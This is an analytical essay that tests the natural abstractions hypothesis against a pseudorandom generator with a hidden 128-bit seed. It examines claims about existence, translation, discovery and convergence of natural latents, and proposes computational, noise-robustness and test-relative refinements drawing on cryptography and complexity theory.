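McAllister concludes that every pattern is real. He argues that any string can serve as a pattern in any data of the same length, provided one adds a remainder, and that something in the world must have caused each component. On this view, the true seed is no more real than any other, because a wrong seed's output, together with about 384 corrections, also reproduces the printout. This gives up too much, because it can't distinguish the one seed the box ran on from the others.

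In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse comes closer to the difficulty by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. Millhouse argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is well instantiated. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The hidden seed passes this test even though nobody can read it off the printout, because a very short program can find it by trying every seed in turn and stopping at the one that prints these bits. That program would run for trillions of years, but its length doesn't reflect its running time. If the test also limited running time, the seed would fail.

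### Real or usable

That leaves two ways to describe the seed. One is to call it real but not usable, where "usable" means that a given observer can find and exploit the pattern. This fits how people talk about discoveries. Kasiski broke the Vigenère cipher by finding a regularity that had been in its ciphertexts throughout three centuries of failed attempts. It also explains why the factory worker wins. Dennett himself says that a chart of the Maine coast is better for sailing there than a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately, and the worker's bets succeed for a similar reason.

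The drawback of calling such structure real is that "real" loses its connection with evidence that anyone could gather. The manufacturer's other box, which draws a separate seed for each block, differs from the first in what its blocks really share, but no bounded observer could discover this from printouts. McAllister holds that a distinction between structures is idle if it makes no difference to the data. His example is the nineteenth-century distinction between a magnet moving past a wire and a wire moving past a magnet, which Einstein dropped in 1905 because the currents were the same. The two boxes are not quite like that, because their printouts do differ. Dora could tell them apart, and so could anyone who opened the boxes. Still, a bounded observer who calls such structure real can almost never say that some data contain no real pattern. A defender of beliefs also can no longer argue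 that beliefs are useful for prediction because they are real. Dennett's own argument survives, since it goes from predictive success to reality.

The other way is to make reality relative to the observer, so that the seed is real for the factory worker but not for Emil. "Real" then stays tied to prediction, and the destroyed key needs no special treatment, because the seed is real for nobody once the last copy is gone. But this implies that the worker and Emil don't disagree about whether the seed is real, which is odd, because the worker can settle the question by giving Emil the 128-bit seed. Emil would check it against a printout he has had for weeks, and would naturally say that he had been wrong.

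If a pattern is real only relative to an observer, its reality also comes in degrees that have little to do with the data. Someone with 100 leaked bits of the seed can find the rest in minutes, while someone with 60 would need enormous resources, and there is no obvious point between them at which the pattern begins to exist. On this view, old messages encrypted with DES would have acquired real patterns in 1998 for the owners of one machine that could break the cipher. It seems better to say that the machine made existing patterns usable, and to state separately how much computation, and which key, each observer needs.

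## Deciding which claims the hidden seed refutes

If structure can be real without being usable, one example of hidden structure can refute a claim about what minds will use and leave a claim about what exists untouched. Accounts that look for a system's natural summary in the information its parts share make claims of both kinds. *Natural Abstractions* breaks Wentworth's programme into nine claims, but four are enough to judge the box that prints 768 bits from a 128-bit seed:

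- Existence: the system has a natural latent.
- Translation: if two agents make the same predictions, one agent's natural latent is a function of whatever latent the other uses to explain how the parts are related.
- Discovery: capable minds will find a natural latent where there is one, and use it.
- Convergence: as minds become more capable, they will come to use the same natural latents.

### Existence

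The seed supports this claim, since it meets the two conditions better than most everyday examples do. Emil treats the printout as coin tosses, so his only natural latent is a constant. This doesn't contradict the claim, because a natural latent belongs to a probability distribution, and his distribution differs from the generator's. The seed refutes only the view that a system has a single natural latent for every observer.

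Wentworth has suggested a way to define latents without choosing an observer. In a remark that *Natural Abstractions* quotes, he imagines someone who can see the exact state of the universe and finds the shortest program that prints it. The latents are the variables inside that program. Several programs of nearly the same length might give a variable slightly different values, so even complete knowledge of the world could leave some uncertainty about that variable's value.

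The seed also qualifies on this view. The shortest description of a warehouse full of printouts would contain the generator once and a seed for each printout, with almost no uncertainty about any of the seeds. But finding this description takes at least Dora's unlimited computing time. The definition no longer depends on a particular observer's beliefs, but it still depends on an imaginary observer with abilities no real observer could have.

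### Translation

The theorem applies only to agents with the same predictive distribution. Dora gives each possible printout a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and Emil gives it 2⁻⁷⁶⁸, so the theorem does not apply to them. Emil's constant does not determine Dora's seed, but this does not refute the theorem.

The theorem becomes false if we loosen its premise to require only that no efficient test can tell the two agents' predictions apart. Emil's and Fay's models meet this weaker requirement, since Fay's model runs the generator on a random seed. In Fay's model the seed is a natural latent, and in Emil's a constant explains how the blocks are related. The loosened theorem would make the seed a function of that constant, which it is not.

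The real theorem does allow for errors, but it measures them in bits, and Emil's are large. Wentworth and Lorell prove a supporting result about models that are only approximately right. Variables that are independent in the model are also independent in reality, with an error no larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For Emil the divergence is 640 bits. The actual error from treating the three blocks as independent is 3 × 128 − 128 = 256 bits, which is within the limit. For any two blocks the error is 128 bits. The translation bound then allows 128 bits of uncertainty about the seed, which is all the entropy the seed has, so the bound guarantees nothing.

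Now suppose both agents know the generator and reason from the correct distribution. Alice keeps the first block as her summary of the printout. Bob arrives late and keeps the second. Both summaries are natural latents, because either block determines the seed and the seed determines everything else. By the theorem, each is a function of the other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls two such latents approximately isomorphic, meaning that "each encodes the other".

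But neither agent can carry out the translation, since an efficient procedure for computing one block from the other would break the generator. If Alice had kept the seed, she could compute Bob's block in a fraction of a second, but he still couldn't compute her seed. The theorem gives the same guarantee whether the translation takes a fraction of a second or trillions of years.

The hidden seed therefore doesn't refute the translation claim as Wentworth and Lorell state it. They write that natural latents ensure translation "in principle", and that agents "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. That work means counting rolls for a biased die, but running up to 2¹²⁸ trials for the seed. The theorem's proof doesn't show that people could actually do the translation.

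The difference matters for one use that *Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes, in which a researcher searches a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose two batches of die rolls are independent given some of these activations, and she can estimate those activations from either batch. They must then correspond to what she calls the die's bias. If a network instead held the seed of a printout, the corresponding activations would meet both conditions, but she couldn't confirm that either block of the printout determines them. She would miss the seed, but the method wouldn't lead her to mistake something else for it.

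### Discovery

If the generator is secure, the seed refutes the discovery claim for every bounded mind that has not been given the seed. An efficient procedure for recovering seeds from printouts would be a successful attack on the generator, however intelligent the mind using it. If one mind can try 2⁶⁰ seeds, a mind a billion times faster still has only about a one in 295 billion chance of finding a given 128-bit seed by trial in the same time.

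Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to use natural latents: minds have narrow internal channels, and they need to cope with missing inputs. Both reasons fail here. For somebody who can invert the generator, the smallest useful summary to send through the channel is the seed. But the first block does not improve Emil's predictions of the second at all, so he has no reason to send anything through the channel. Nor can he keep track of the seed in case some inputs go missing, because he can't recover it from any number of blocks.

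Both reasons also apply to a factory worker who has a copy of the seed. Sending 128 bits through a narrow channel is easier than sending a 256-bit block, and if some blocks are lost, the worker can check any surviving block against the seed. A mind that already has a natural latent may well prefer it to other summaries. The hidden seed refutes the further inference that a mind that would prefer such a summary can also find it.

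### Convergence

Whether two minds end up with the same latents depends on how their computing power and keys differ. In the table, the minds in the first three rows watch the 768-bit box, and those in the last row watch generators of many kinds.

| Two minds | Where their latents differ in practice |
|---|---|
| Emil and Fay, who both lack the seed | Nowhere, since both bet as if on coin tosses |
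| Dora and a factory worker with the seed | Nowhere, since both can use the seed |
| Emil and the factory worker, with equal computers | On every printout whose seed the worker has |
| One mind that can try 2⁴⁰ seeds and one that can try 2⁶⁰ | On generators with seeds of roughly 41 to 60 bits |

The third row is the clearest failure, because neither mind is more capable than the other in any ordinary sense. In the last row, the weaker mind could catch up with a machine a million times faster. By then the stronger mind may also have a faster machine, in which case the two will differ on a range of longer seeds.

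*Natural Abstractions* claims that most general minds can learn the same abstractions, though larger minds may track things in more detail than humans can handle. This caveat doesn't cover the seed, because the seed is no longer than sixteen characters of text.

The convergence claim still holds in one direction. Suppose a generator simulates the tosses from the box that secretly picks one of two coins, with a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. Emil can work out the coin from either of two blocks by checking whether most tosses landed heads. With real tosses, the two blocks would give different answers less than once in 10⁵⁶ printouts. Comparing the two answers is itself an efficient test, so if no feasible test can tell simulated tosses from real ones with an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, the answers from simulated tosses differ at most about once in a billion billion printouts. The coin is therefore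 almost perfectly redundant in the true distribution too, and by Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem Dora's latent must almost determine it.

The same reasoning applies to any latent that has few possible values and that a bounded observer can compute efficiently from each part, provided the observer's model is computationally indistinguishable from the truth. A more powerful observer's explanation of the same parts will then contain that latent, but the bounded observer's explanation is not guaranteed to contain the more powerful observer's latents.

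A reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* sketched a conjecture that fits this pattern. An agent's beliefs pass through stages, for example as its computing resources grow. Two agents agree in the long run if, for every stage one reaches, the other eventually reaches a stage that is at least as informative. Emil and Dora could satisfy this, since Emil would find the 128-bit seed once he had enough computing power. But he still couldn't find longer seeds, so agreement in the limit doesn't imply that two minds agree at any stage they actually reach. The reviewer also notes that the agents would come to believe in the same world but might represent it differently.

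### What defenders can reply

Defenders can fairly say that the theorems concern an agent's own probabilistic model and do not cover a bounded observer with a different model. Wentworth made the same point about the wider programme in 2022. When Filan asked him which agents should converge, he said the mathematics did not yet explicitly address the question. This reply fully protects the claims about existence and translation, but it does not support the claims about discovery and convergence, which concern what minds actually do.

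Wentworth also has an argument about selection. He accepts that an optimal strategy could encrypt everything internally, but he expects two other properties to rule this out. These are robustness to small changes in the data and broadness, which means that many nearby settings of a system's parameters work about equally well.

Broadness does count against internal encryption. A network that encrypts in its early layers and decrypts in its late ones needs matching keys in both places. With 128-bit keys, only one in 2¹²⁸ pairs of keys matches, and a single wrong bit can turn the output into noise. Training that improves a network by small steps is unlikely to find such a setting. Robustness to changed data is a weaker objection, because correct decryption returns exactly what was encrypted, whatever the data. Filan mentioned a related finding that networks can memorise images of random pixels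 with random labels, but that this takes longer than learning from real images.

The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that trained systems won't scramble their own concepts. But the seed is in the environment, and there broadness is evidence against the discovery claim. If the box uses one fixed key for all its printouts, a network with that key built in would predict the box far better than any rival, but networks with nearly the right key would do no better than chance. Selection for broad solutions would therefore lead to the coin-toss model and miss the natural latent.

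### What critics have said

Critics have mostly objected that abstractions depend on the observer, usually on its senses or goals. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post from November 2024, argues that two systems will converge on the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. One of its examples is a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. A player who scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A player who scores for a white rim and a black centre will form different concepts. A player with plenty of memory may form none, because it can store the right move for every square.

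Wentworth replied under the post that the systems' environments need only be mostly the same. Different senses matter less as systems become more capable. For example, humans can't see infrared or radio waves but have useful concepts of both. The systems' goals and constraints can also differ, as long as they push each system towards general-purpose abilities and it acquires them. He counts a lack of convergence among such systems as a standard example of what would falsify his hypothesis.

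He added that a system can avoid natural abstractions by reasoning at a lower level, which is correct but takes more computation, or by being wrong. In his words, "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." This is true of the factory worker, who uses the seed to predict the second block correctly with little computation. But the claim covers only the computation needed to use an abstraction, not the computation needed to find it. It also leaves out Emil, whose reasoning takes little computation and whose probabilities no efficient test can refute, even though they don't help him predict the next bit.

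The same post contains a test that is more useful here than the grid. If someone from a remote island who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, that is no evidence against the hypothesis. It would be evidence if he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still had no such concept. Emil is like the programmer. He has studied thousands of printouts, each containing everything needed to identify its seed, and he still hasn't found one. Wentworth could answer that the seed itself, stored in the box's memory, is a part of the environment that Emil has not encountered. But a person who has never seen snow learns what it is from a few examples, while more printouts would not help Emil. He would learn the seed only if somebody told him.

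In a February 2024 exchange, Wentworth accepted that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure. He gave the example of a gas, where collisions amplify tiny errors, so someone predicting where one molecule will be much later can do no better than use pressure, volume and temperature. He noted an exception for an observer who cares only about something unpredictable, such as a late digit of one molecule's position, for whom the best summary is empty. Emil's constant is such a summary. But Wentworth also said that there are basically no natural abstractions that humans could not pick up when they needed to. The seed is a counterexample to that claim if "natural abstraction" means anything that meets the natural latent conditions.

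Chan, Lang and Jenner made broader criticisms in *Natural Abstractions*. One is that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but that shared information can disappear if we describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. Another criticism is that several theorems hold only at infinite distance, whereas people use abstractions at ordinary distances, such as the speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

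The hidden seed adds a computational side to the first of these criticisms. Dora can rewrite each printout as a seed followed by 640 zeros, and in that form its parts share no information. Emil can't make this change of variables, although with the generator's code he could easily reverse it.

Most of these discussions mention computation only in general terms, if at all. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses limits on memory and processing speed, and the 2024 exchange touches on computational constraints, but neither mentions cryptography. The reviewer who proposed the agreement conjecture wants the programme to study which abstractions a mind can learn, given the data and computation required. Of these critics, only Chan, Lang and Jenner use a cryptographic example, the one-way permutation. Wentworth agreed with their criticism that his results ignored how minds represent information,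 and said he was mainly working on that problem at the time.

Their example is milder than the printout. Suppose one part of a system is a random string and the other is its image under the permutation. The string is then a natural latent, and an observer who sees the first part can read it directly. An observer who sees both parts can apply the permutation to the first and discover that they are related. With the printout, a bounded observer who sees all the parts can't tell that they have anything in common.

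### Whether such cases are too rare to matter

A defender can accept all this and reply that almost nothing in the world resembles the box. One strange box can refute a universal claim, but Wentworth's hypothesis is about what usually happens. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page that quotes his early wording, says that "most systems" have short summaries of what matters far away, and that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will use them. He also told Filan that some human concepts could fail to match any natural boundary without refuting the hypothesis.

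The reply needs evidence that such cases are rare, and ordinary observation can't supply it. A bounded observer can't distinguish the box that uses one seed for all its blocks from the box that draws a separate seed for each. A scientist who has never noticed hidden redundancy in nature would have had the same experience whether it was common or absent. The evidence has to come from the processes that produce the data. A defender would need to show that natural processes seldom copy information into many places while also scrambling it beyond recovery. *Natural Abstractions* reports Wentworth's view that noise and chaos destroy most information over distance. That would help the defender if they really destroy it, but much less if they only scramble it.

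Even if hidden structure is common, it might do little harm to convergence. Structure that no attainable mind can use leaves all of them with the same usable concepts, as it does Emil and Fay. Structure that only some attainable minds can use, such as messages encrypted with a 56-bit key in 1998, threatens convergence more. A defender of convergence should therefore show how much useful structure lies in this middle range, where a better computer or a leaked key determines whether a mind can use it.

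Researchers could test this by training systems with very different amounts of computing power on the same data and comparing the latents they find. They could also plant generators with seeds of 10, 20 or 30 bits in the data and see at what seed length each system stops finding them. If larger systems kept finding important latents that smaller ones missed, convergence would fail in practice. If the larger systems found the same latents but estimated them more precisely, the reply would hold for data of that kind.

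The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. Wentworth and Lorell cite work suggesting that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, but that work doesn't test what happens when one mind has a key and another doesn't. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim, but Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that the programme had produced no major experiments.

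## Adding a limit on computation to the account

The seed meets the natural latent conditions because they require only that a function from each part to the summary exist, however long it takes to evaluate. A theorist who wants to keep temperature but exclude the seed could limit the computation allowed, require the summary to survive noise, or choose in advance the tests it must pass. These changes exclude different things, and they also affect how far a summary is a feature of the world rather than of the people who study it.

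### Summaries that observers can compute

The most direct change is to keep the redundancy condition, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and also require f₁ and f₂ to be efficient. Temperature meets this requirement, because averaging the energies of a sample of molecules takes about one step per molecule, but the seed does not, because an efficient function that computed the seed from any block would break the generator.

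No efficiently computable quantity shared by the blocks can replace the seed. Suppose f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every printout, where f₁ and f₂ are efficient functions and X₁ and X₂ are the first two blocks. A test that accepts whenever the two values match would then accept every printout. If no feasible test has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, this test must also accept random strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰. But the blocks of a random string are independent, and independent values can agree this often only if both are nearly always the same fixed value. The shared quantity is therefore effectively constant.

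Mediation has to change as well. The blocks still share 128 bits, which a constant does not account for, so with the new redundancy condition alone the printout has no natural latent at all. A matching version of mediation requires that

(X₁, X₂, Λ) and (X₁′, X₂, Λ) are computationally indistinguishable,

where X₁′ is a fresh draw of the first part given Λ. The original condition requires the two distributions to be identical. Under the weaker condition a constant mediates between the blocks, so the constant becomes the natural latent. This fits the way Emil and Fay actually bet.

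A form of the translation theorem still holds. Suppose efficient functions f₁ and f₂ compute Alice's latent from X₁ and X₂ respectively, so that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and suppose Bob's latent mediates in the new sense. Bob draws X₁′ from his model, given his latent, and computes f₁(X₁′). This must nearly always equal f₂(X₂), because otherwise comparing the two values would efficiently distinguish the two distributions. Bob therefore gets Alice's value and errs at most about once in a billion billion tries.

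This works only if Bob can draw X₁′, which the conditions don't guarantee. Suppose both parts are copies of one random 128-bit string s. Alice uses s as her latent, and Bob uses q(s), where q is a one-way permutation. Anyone can compute either latent from either part, and each latent makes the parts independent, so by the original theorem Alice and Bob have the same concept. Alice can compute Bob's latent from hers, but Bob can't feasibly compute hers or generate X₁ from his, because both require inverting q. A definition that makes translation practical must therefore limit the computation needed both to get the latent from the parts and to generate the parts from the latent.

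### Information that flows one way

The approximate version of the theorem, which measures errors in bits, is harder to preserve when computation is limited. Its proof relies on the symmetry of mutual information, which means that X₁ contains as much information about a latent as the latent contains about X₁.

For Dora, the seed and the printout each save 128 bits of the other. This symmetry fails for Fay, who knows the generator but not the seed. The seed saves her all 768 bits of a printout, but the printout saves her none of the seed's 128 bits. (This assumes that the generator hides its whole seed, unlike the 257-bit construction described earlier, which prints half of its input openly.)

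Kolmogorov suggested in the 1960s that people study what happens to the symmetry of Kolmogorov complexity under a time limit. In the 1990s Longpré and Mocas, and then Longpré and Watanabe, proved that if symmetry held under a time limit, there would be no one-way functions. They asked whether the converse was also true. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, proved a version of it. Let pKᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps when it can also read a typical random string. Leaving aside a technicality about input lengths, one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces pairs (x, y) for which

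pKᵗ(x, y) < pKᵗ(x | y) + pKᵗ(y) − log t

a noticeable fraction of the time. A seed x and a block y from the second box are such a pair, with the right side nearly 128 bits larger.

The proof uses a property called conditional coding, which holds if someone who has y can efficiently recover x from a description of about log₂(1/D(x | y)) bits, where D(x | y) is the probability of x given y. Given a printout, the right seed has a probability of almost exactly 1, so if the property held, an observer could efficiently recover the seed from a description of only a few bits. A secure generator rules this out. In the other direction, if there are no one-way functions, a hash of about the right length can serve as the description of x, and an observer can recover x by inverting the hash.

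The efficiency requirement excludes seeds only if one-way functions exist, but in that case information is also asymmetric, so we can no longer exchange one kind of information for the other in the proofs. If one-way functions don't exist, symmetry holds for most pairs from any efficient source, but bounded observers can then find seeds, so the requirement excludes none of them. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) extends part of this link to randomized programs, showing that if symmetry holds on average for them, every one-way function can be broken in polynomial time. Hirahara and his colleagues had needed slightly longer running times.

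Nobody has proved that symmetry fails for programs with a polynomial time limit. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that it does fail for a measure of Leonid Levin's, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. They also study imaginary programs that can guess instantly and spend time only on checking their guesses. For these programs, symmetry holds up to a small error for most pairs from any efficient source. Such guesses would help Fay, who can check a seed but can't find one. This suggests that the asymmetry comes from the time that searching takes.

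Levin's measure also allows a graded version of the efficiency requirement. For Fay, the difficulty of recovering the seed from a block is about 128 bits, because a short program can do it but must run for about 2¹²⁸ steps. If somebody leaks 100 bits of the seed, the difficulty falls to about 28 bits. Recovering a DES key has a difficulty of about 56 bits, while averaging ten thousand energies has a difficulty of about 13 bits plus the length of a short program. A theorist could report this number for every latent without choosing a cutoff for "efficient". It depends on the parts, the latent and the type of computer (a quantum computer would reduce the seed's difficulty to about 64 bits), but not on any particular mind. This seems to me the best way to combine the efficiency requirement with the claim that summaries belong to the world.

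A limit on computation also weakens the telephone theorem. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, even randomised processing can increase the information one string holds about another by d bits only with a probability on the order of 2⁻ᵈ. Usable information can increase much more easily. Suppose one player in the line encrypts the message with a 56-bit key and throws the key away. The next few players, who have only pencil and paper, hear noise. Then a player with the 1998 machine that broke DES recovers the message. Usable information has dropped to zero and then risen, so we can no longer argue that it must settle down. The argument works again if we count as usable whatever any efficient procedure can extract and require every player to be efficient, because two efficient steps in a row are still efficient.

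### Summaries that survive noise

Real instruments make errors, so we might require that an observer be able to recover the summary from noisy copies of the parts. This requirement can be stated without reference to computation. Temperature meets it very well. If each reading of a molecule's energy is typically off by 10%, and the errors are independent, the average of ten thousand readings is off by about 0.1%.

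The seed does well too. Suppose noise flips each bit of the printout with a probability of 0.1. The entropy of such a flip is 0.469 bits, so each noisy bit still carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the original. In principle, then, about

128 / 0.531 ≈ 241

noisy bits are enough to determine the seed. The full printout has 768 bits, of which about 77 will be wrong. The expected number of wrong seeds that fit it as well as the right one is about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻⁴⁰⁸, or 2⁻²⁸⁰. A single 256-bit block is only just long enough, and an unlucky one with 31 flips instead of the expected 26 leaves a few dozen wrong seeds in the running. But if we cut the printout into two halves of 384 bits, each half determines the seed almost perfectly, and the seed remains a natural latent of the noisy halves.

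Noise of this kind destroys some summaries that are easy to compute. For example, anyone with either of two identical copies of a 768-bit record can tell whether the number of ones is odd. After a tenth of a copy's bits have flipped at random, the answer from that copy is no better than a coin toss. Tolerance of measurement noise and ease of computation are therefore separate properties, and the seed tolerates noise but is not easy to compute.

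#### Hidden structure built to resist noise

Cryptographers have tried to build hidden structure that survives noise even when its owner uses the same key many times. A pseudorandom code is a keyed error-correcting scheme whose outputs look random to any bounded observer without the key, however many they collect. The key's owner can recognise an output even after random errors. Such codes are useful for marking text or images as AI-generated, because the mark should be invisible to readers and survive small changes.

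The box with a fixed key, which prints random 128-bit strings next to their encryptions, is a simple example. The owner decrypts the encrypted string in each pair and checks whether it still matches the other string. If 1% of the bits are wrong, about one 256-bit pair in 13 has no errors. If 10% are wrong, about one in 500 billion does. Shorter pairs are more likely to be error-free, but then the random strings start to repeat, and their encryptions repeat with them, which reveals the pattern.

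Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, show that this difficulty is fundamental. If the error rate shrinks towards zero as the outputs get longer, a similar construction by Ghentiyala and Guruswami works from any one-way function. If the rate stays constant, almost none of the standard cryptographic tools can provide a construction's security when used as black boxes, meaning without relying on how they work inside. Every known code that tolerates a constant rate either has an attack that takes only slightly more than polynomial time or depends on a specialised assumption. A constant rate of noise therefore makes reusable hidden structure hard to build, though better codes may still exist. Someone who knows the seed of a single printout can still detect its structure despite the noise. The factory worker can reprint it and count about 77 disagreements,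 while a random string would give about 384.

#### Noise inside the system

Noise has a much greater effect when it disturbs the process that produces the data. The generator with a 128-bit state prints one bit each round and computes the next state from the current one. If noise flips each bit of the state with probability 0.1 between rounds, every round adds 128 × 0.469, or about 60, bits of fresh randomness. After three rounds the state is almost independent of the seed, and even Dora could find no shared information between widely separated blocks of output.

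Rarer flips take longer to have the same effect. If each bit of the state flips once in a million rounds on average, the noise adds about 0.0027 bits a round and takes about 47,000 rounds to add 128 bits. Parts of the printout much closer together than this still share hidden structure, but distant parts don't.

Garg and his colleagues prove a general fact that explains why a generator is so vulnerable. Suppose a constant fraction of a random string's bits are flipped, and a function is applied to the result. If no output of the function has a probability above τ, somebody who knows the original string can guess the output with a probability of at most a fixed power of τ, which is small when τ is small. The generator's next state is such a function, since its 2¹²⁸ values are equally likely. A temperature rounded to the nearest degree has only a few likely values, so the argument doesn't apply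 to it. Collisions in a sealed container also conserve the total energy, however unpredictable they are.

The account could require summaries to survive noise inside the system. This requirement doesn't refer to observers, because the amount of noise is a physical fact. Of the changes considered here, it best preserves the idea that summaries belong to the world. But it excludes the seed only where the noise is strong enough. Computer memory has very few errors, so the seed still counts as a summary of the second box.

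### Summaries relative to a set of tests

A theorist could also stop looking for one summary that serves everybody, and instead choose a set of tests and an allowed error ε. A summary would then be anything that behaves like the system on all of those tests to within ε. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that a simple summary of this kind always exists.

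Let x be the state of a system, and let g(x) be any quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on it, however complicated the dependence. Let F be a set of tests, each of which also gives a number between −1 and 1. Then there is a function h, built by simple operations from at most about 1/ε² of the tests, such that

|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε for every f in F,

where E is the average over the states. In other words, no test in F has a noticeably different correlation with h than with g.

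The proof is a short procedure. Start with h = 0. If some test f has a correlation with the error, E[f(g − h)], that is greater than ε, replace h by h + εf. If the correlation is less than −ε, subtract εf instead. Stop when no such test is left. Each change reduces the average squared error by

E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h − εf)²] = 2εE[f(g − h)] − ε²E[f²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so the procedure stops after at most 1/ε² changes, or 100 when ε = 0.1. This version can push h outside the range from −1 to 1. Trevisan and his colleagues cut off the excess at each step and prove the same limit with a slightly different measure of error.

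#### What the procedure finds

The box described earlier uses a generator to simulate one of two coins, with a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. Let x be the first 512 tosses, which are enough to determine the seed, and let g(x) be the next toss, with heads as +1 and tails as −1. Let F contain every efficient test. One such test gives +1 if most of the 512 tosses were heads and −1 otherwise. The next toss matches this test's output 90% of the time, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

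Suppose ε = 0.1 and the procedure picks this majority test every time. After seven changes, h is 0.7 times the result of the test, and the remaining correlation of 0.1 is within the allowed error. No other efficient test has a larger remaining correlation, because once an observer knows the coin, the next toss looks like a fresh toss of it. The summary is therefore the identity of the coin, which is also Emil's natural latent. Dora's test works out the seed and then computes the next toss. If we add it to F, the procedure could pick it instead and reach h = 0.9g after nine changes. For the original box, whose output looks like fair tosses, no efficient test has a noticeable correlation with the next bit, so the procedure stops before making any change and the summary is empty.

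For the gas, g could be whether a pressure gauge will read above a certain value one second from now. The number of tests h needs depends only on ε, so it is the same for a thimbleful of gas as for a roomful. This gives a reason for summaries to be short, which the natural latent conditions did not, although it limits the number of tests rather than the complexity of each.

The theorem is less helpful for matching a whole source of data. Trevisan and his colleagues show that an efficient source can imitate any distribution on n-bit strings that gives no string a probability above 2^(k−n), but the computation required grows like 2ᵏ. For our generator k is 640, so the bound is useless. Coin tosses do imitate the generator well, but that follows from the generator's security, not from the theorem.

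#### Stronger tests and better matches

A summary that passes every test in F can still be wrong about most individual cases. In the coin example, h amounts to an 85% chance of heads when the true figure is 90%. Newer versions of the theorem also require calibration, which means that among the cases to which h gives an 85% chance of heads, about 85% should be heads. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences* (2025) uses a limited form of calibration to characterise pseudoentropy for a whole family of entropy measures. In a stricter form, multicalibration, each test can also depend on the prediction, and this requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that in the worst case the number of observations must grow roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the error. Ignoring constants, that is on the order of a thousand observations for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error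 of 0.01.

The more serious drawback is that the summary depends on F. Trevisan and his colleagues prove that h can't in general be much simpler than the tests it has to pass. For every size s there is a target g such that a test only moderately larger than s can tell g from any h of size s, with a gap of at least 0.9. The summary may therefore fail for an observer slightly more powerful than the ones it was meant for. Even for a fixed F, two researchers can arrive at different summaries. The two will agree to within 2ε on every test in F, but they needn't have any parts in common, and neither is more natural than the other.

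*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) weakens this dependence. It proves that, for a target that takes only the values 0 and 1, there is always a size s at which a summary no larger than s passes every test up to size s¹⁰⁰. The proof searches for s instead of fixing the size of the tests in advance, and it is close to the counting argument above. If a summary fails one of the larger tests, the proof uses that test to improve the summary and moves to a larger s. Each improvement reduces the average squared error by at least ε², so with ε = 0.1 there can be only about a hundred improvements.

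This gives some support to the idea that observers of very different power will share summaries. As observers become more powerful, the extra power can reveal something noticeable about a given target at only a limited number of points, and the same summary works between those points. For a message encrypted with a 56-bit key, one such point comes when observers can try all 2⁵⁶ keys. But the theorem doesn't give the locations of these points. For inputs of n bits, Dwork and Tankala can guarantee only that a suitable size exists somewhere between n and n^(10³⁰⁰), and the upper end of that range is far beyond the capacity of any computer that could be built, so two real observers could still be on opposite sides of one of these points.

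## Testing whether a physical system hides its structure

A limit on computation matters to a theory of natural summaries only where observers have enough data but too little computing power to use it. The box that prints 768 bits from a 128-bit seed was built to be such a case. A warm gas or a cup of mixed coffee also looks like noise, but possibly for other reasons. To find out why a system looks like noise, an observer has to examine the process that produced the data and answer four questions.

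1. Does the observer have all the bits that matter? If some are missing, more computing won't supply them.
2. Is the process reversible, meaning that each state has exactly one possible predecessor? If so, the present state still contains the whole past. If random noise enters along the way, part of the past is gone.
3. Was the starting state simple? If it was, and the process is deterministic, every later state has a short description, however messy it looks.
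4. Can anyone undo the process, either by a feasible calculation or by acting on the system?

Structure is hidden in the cryptographic sense if the observer's data determine it but no feasible procedure can extract it. Most physical examples show something weaker.

### Missing bits

Wentworth's explanation of why different minds agree about a gas depends on missing data. He told Filan that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. Suppose a player knows a ball's position to within a nanometre and the error doubles with every collision. After 26 collisions, the error is about 7 centimetres, more than the width of the ball. Measuring a million times more precisely would let the player predict only 20 more collisions, and a faster computer would add none. Total energy stays predictable because collisions conserve it and so don't amplify errors in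 it, as in the telephone theorem.

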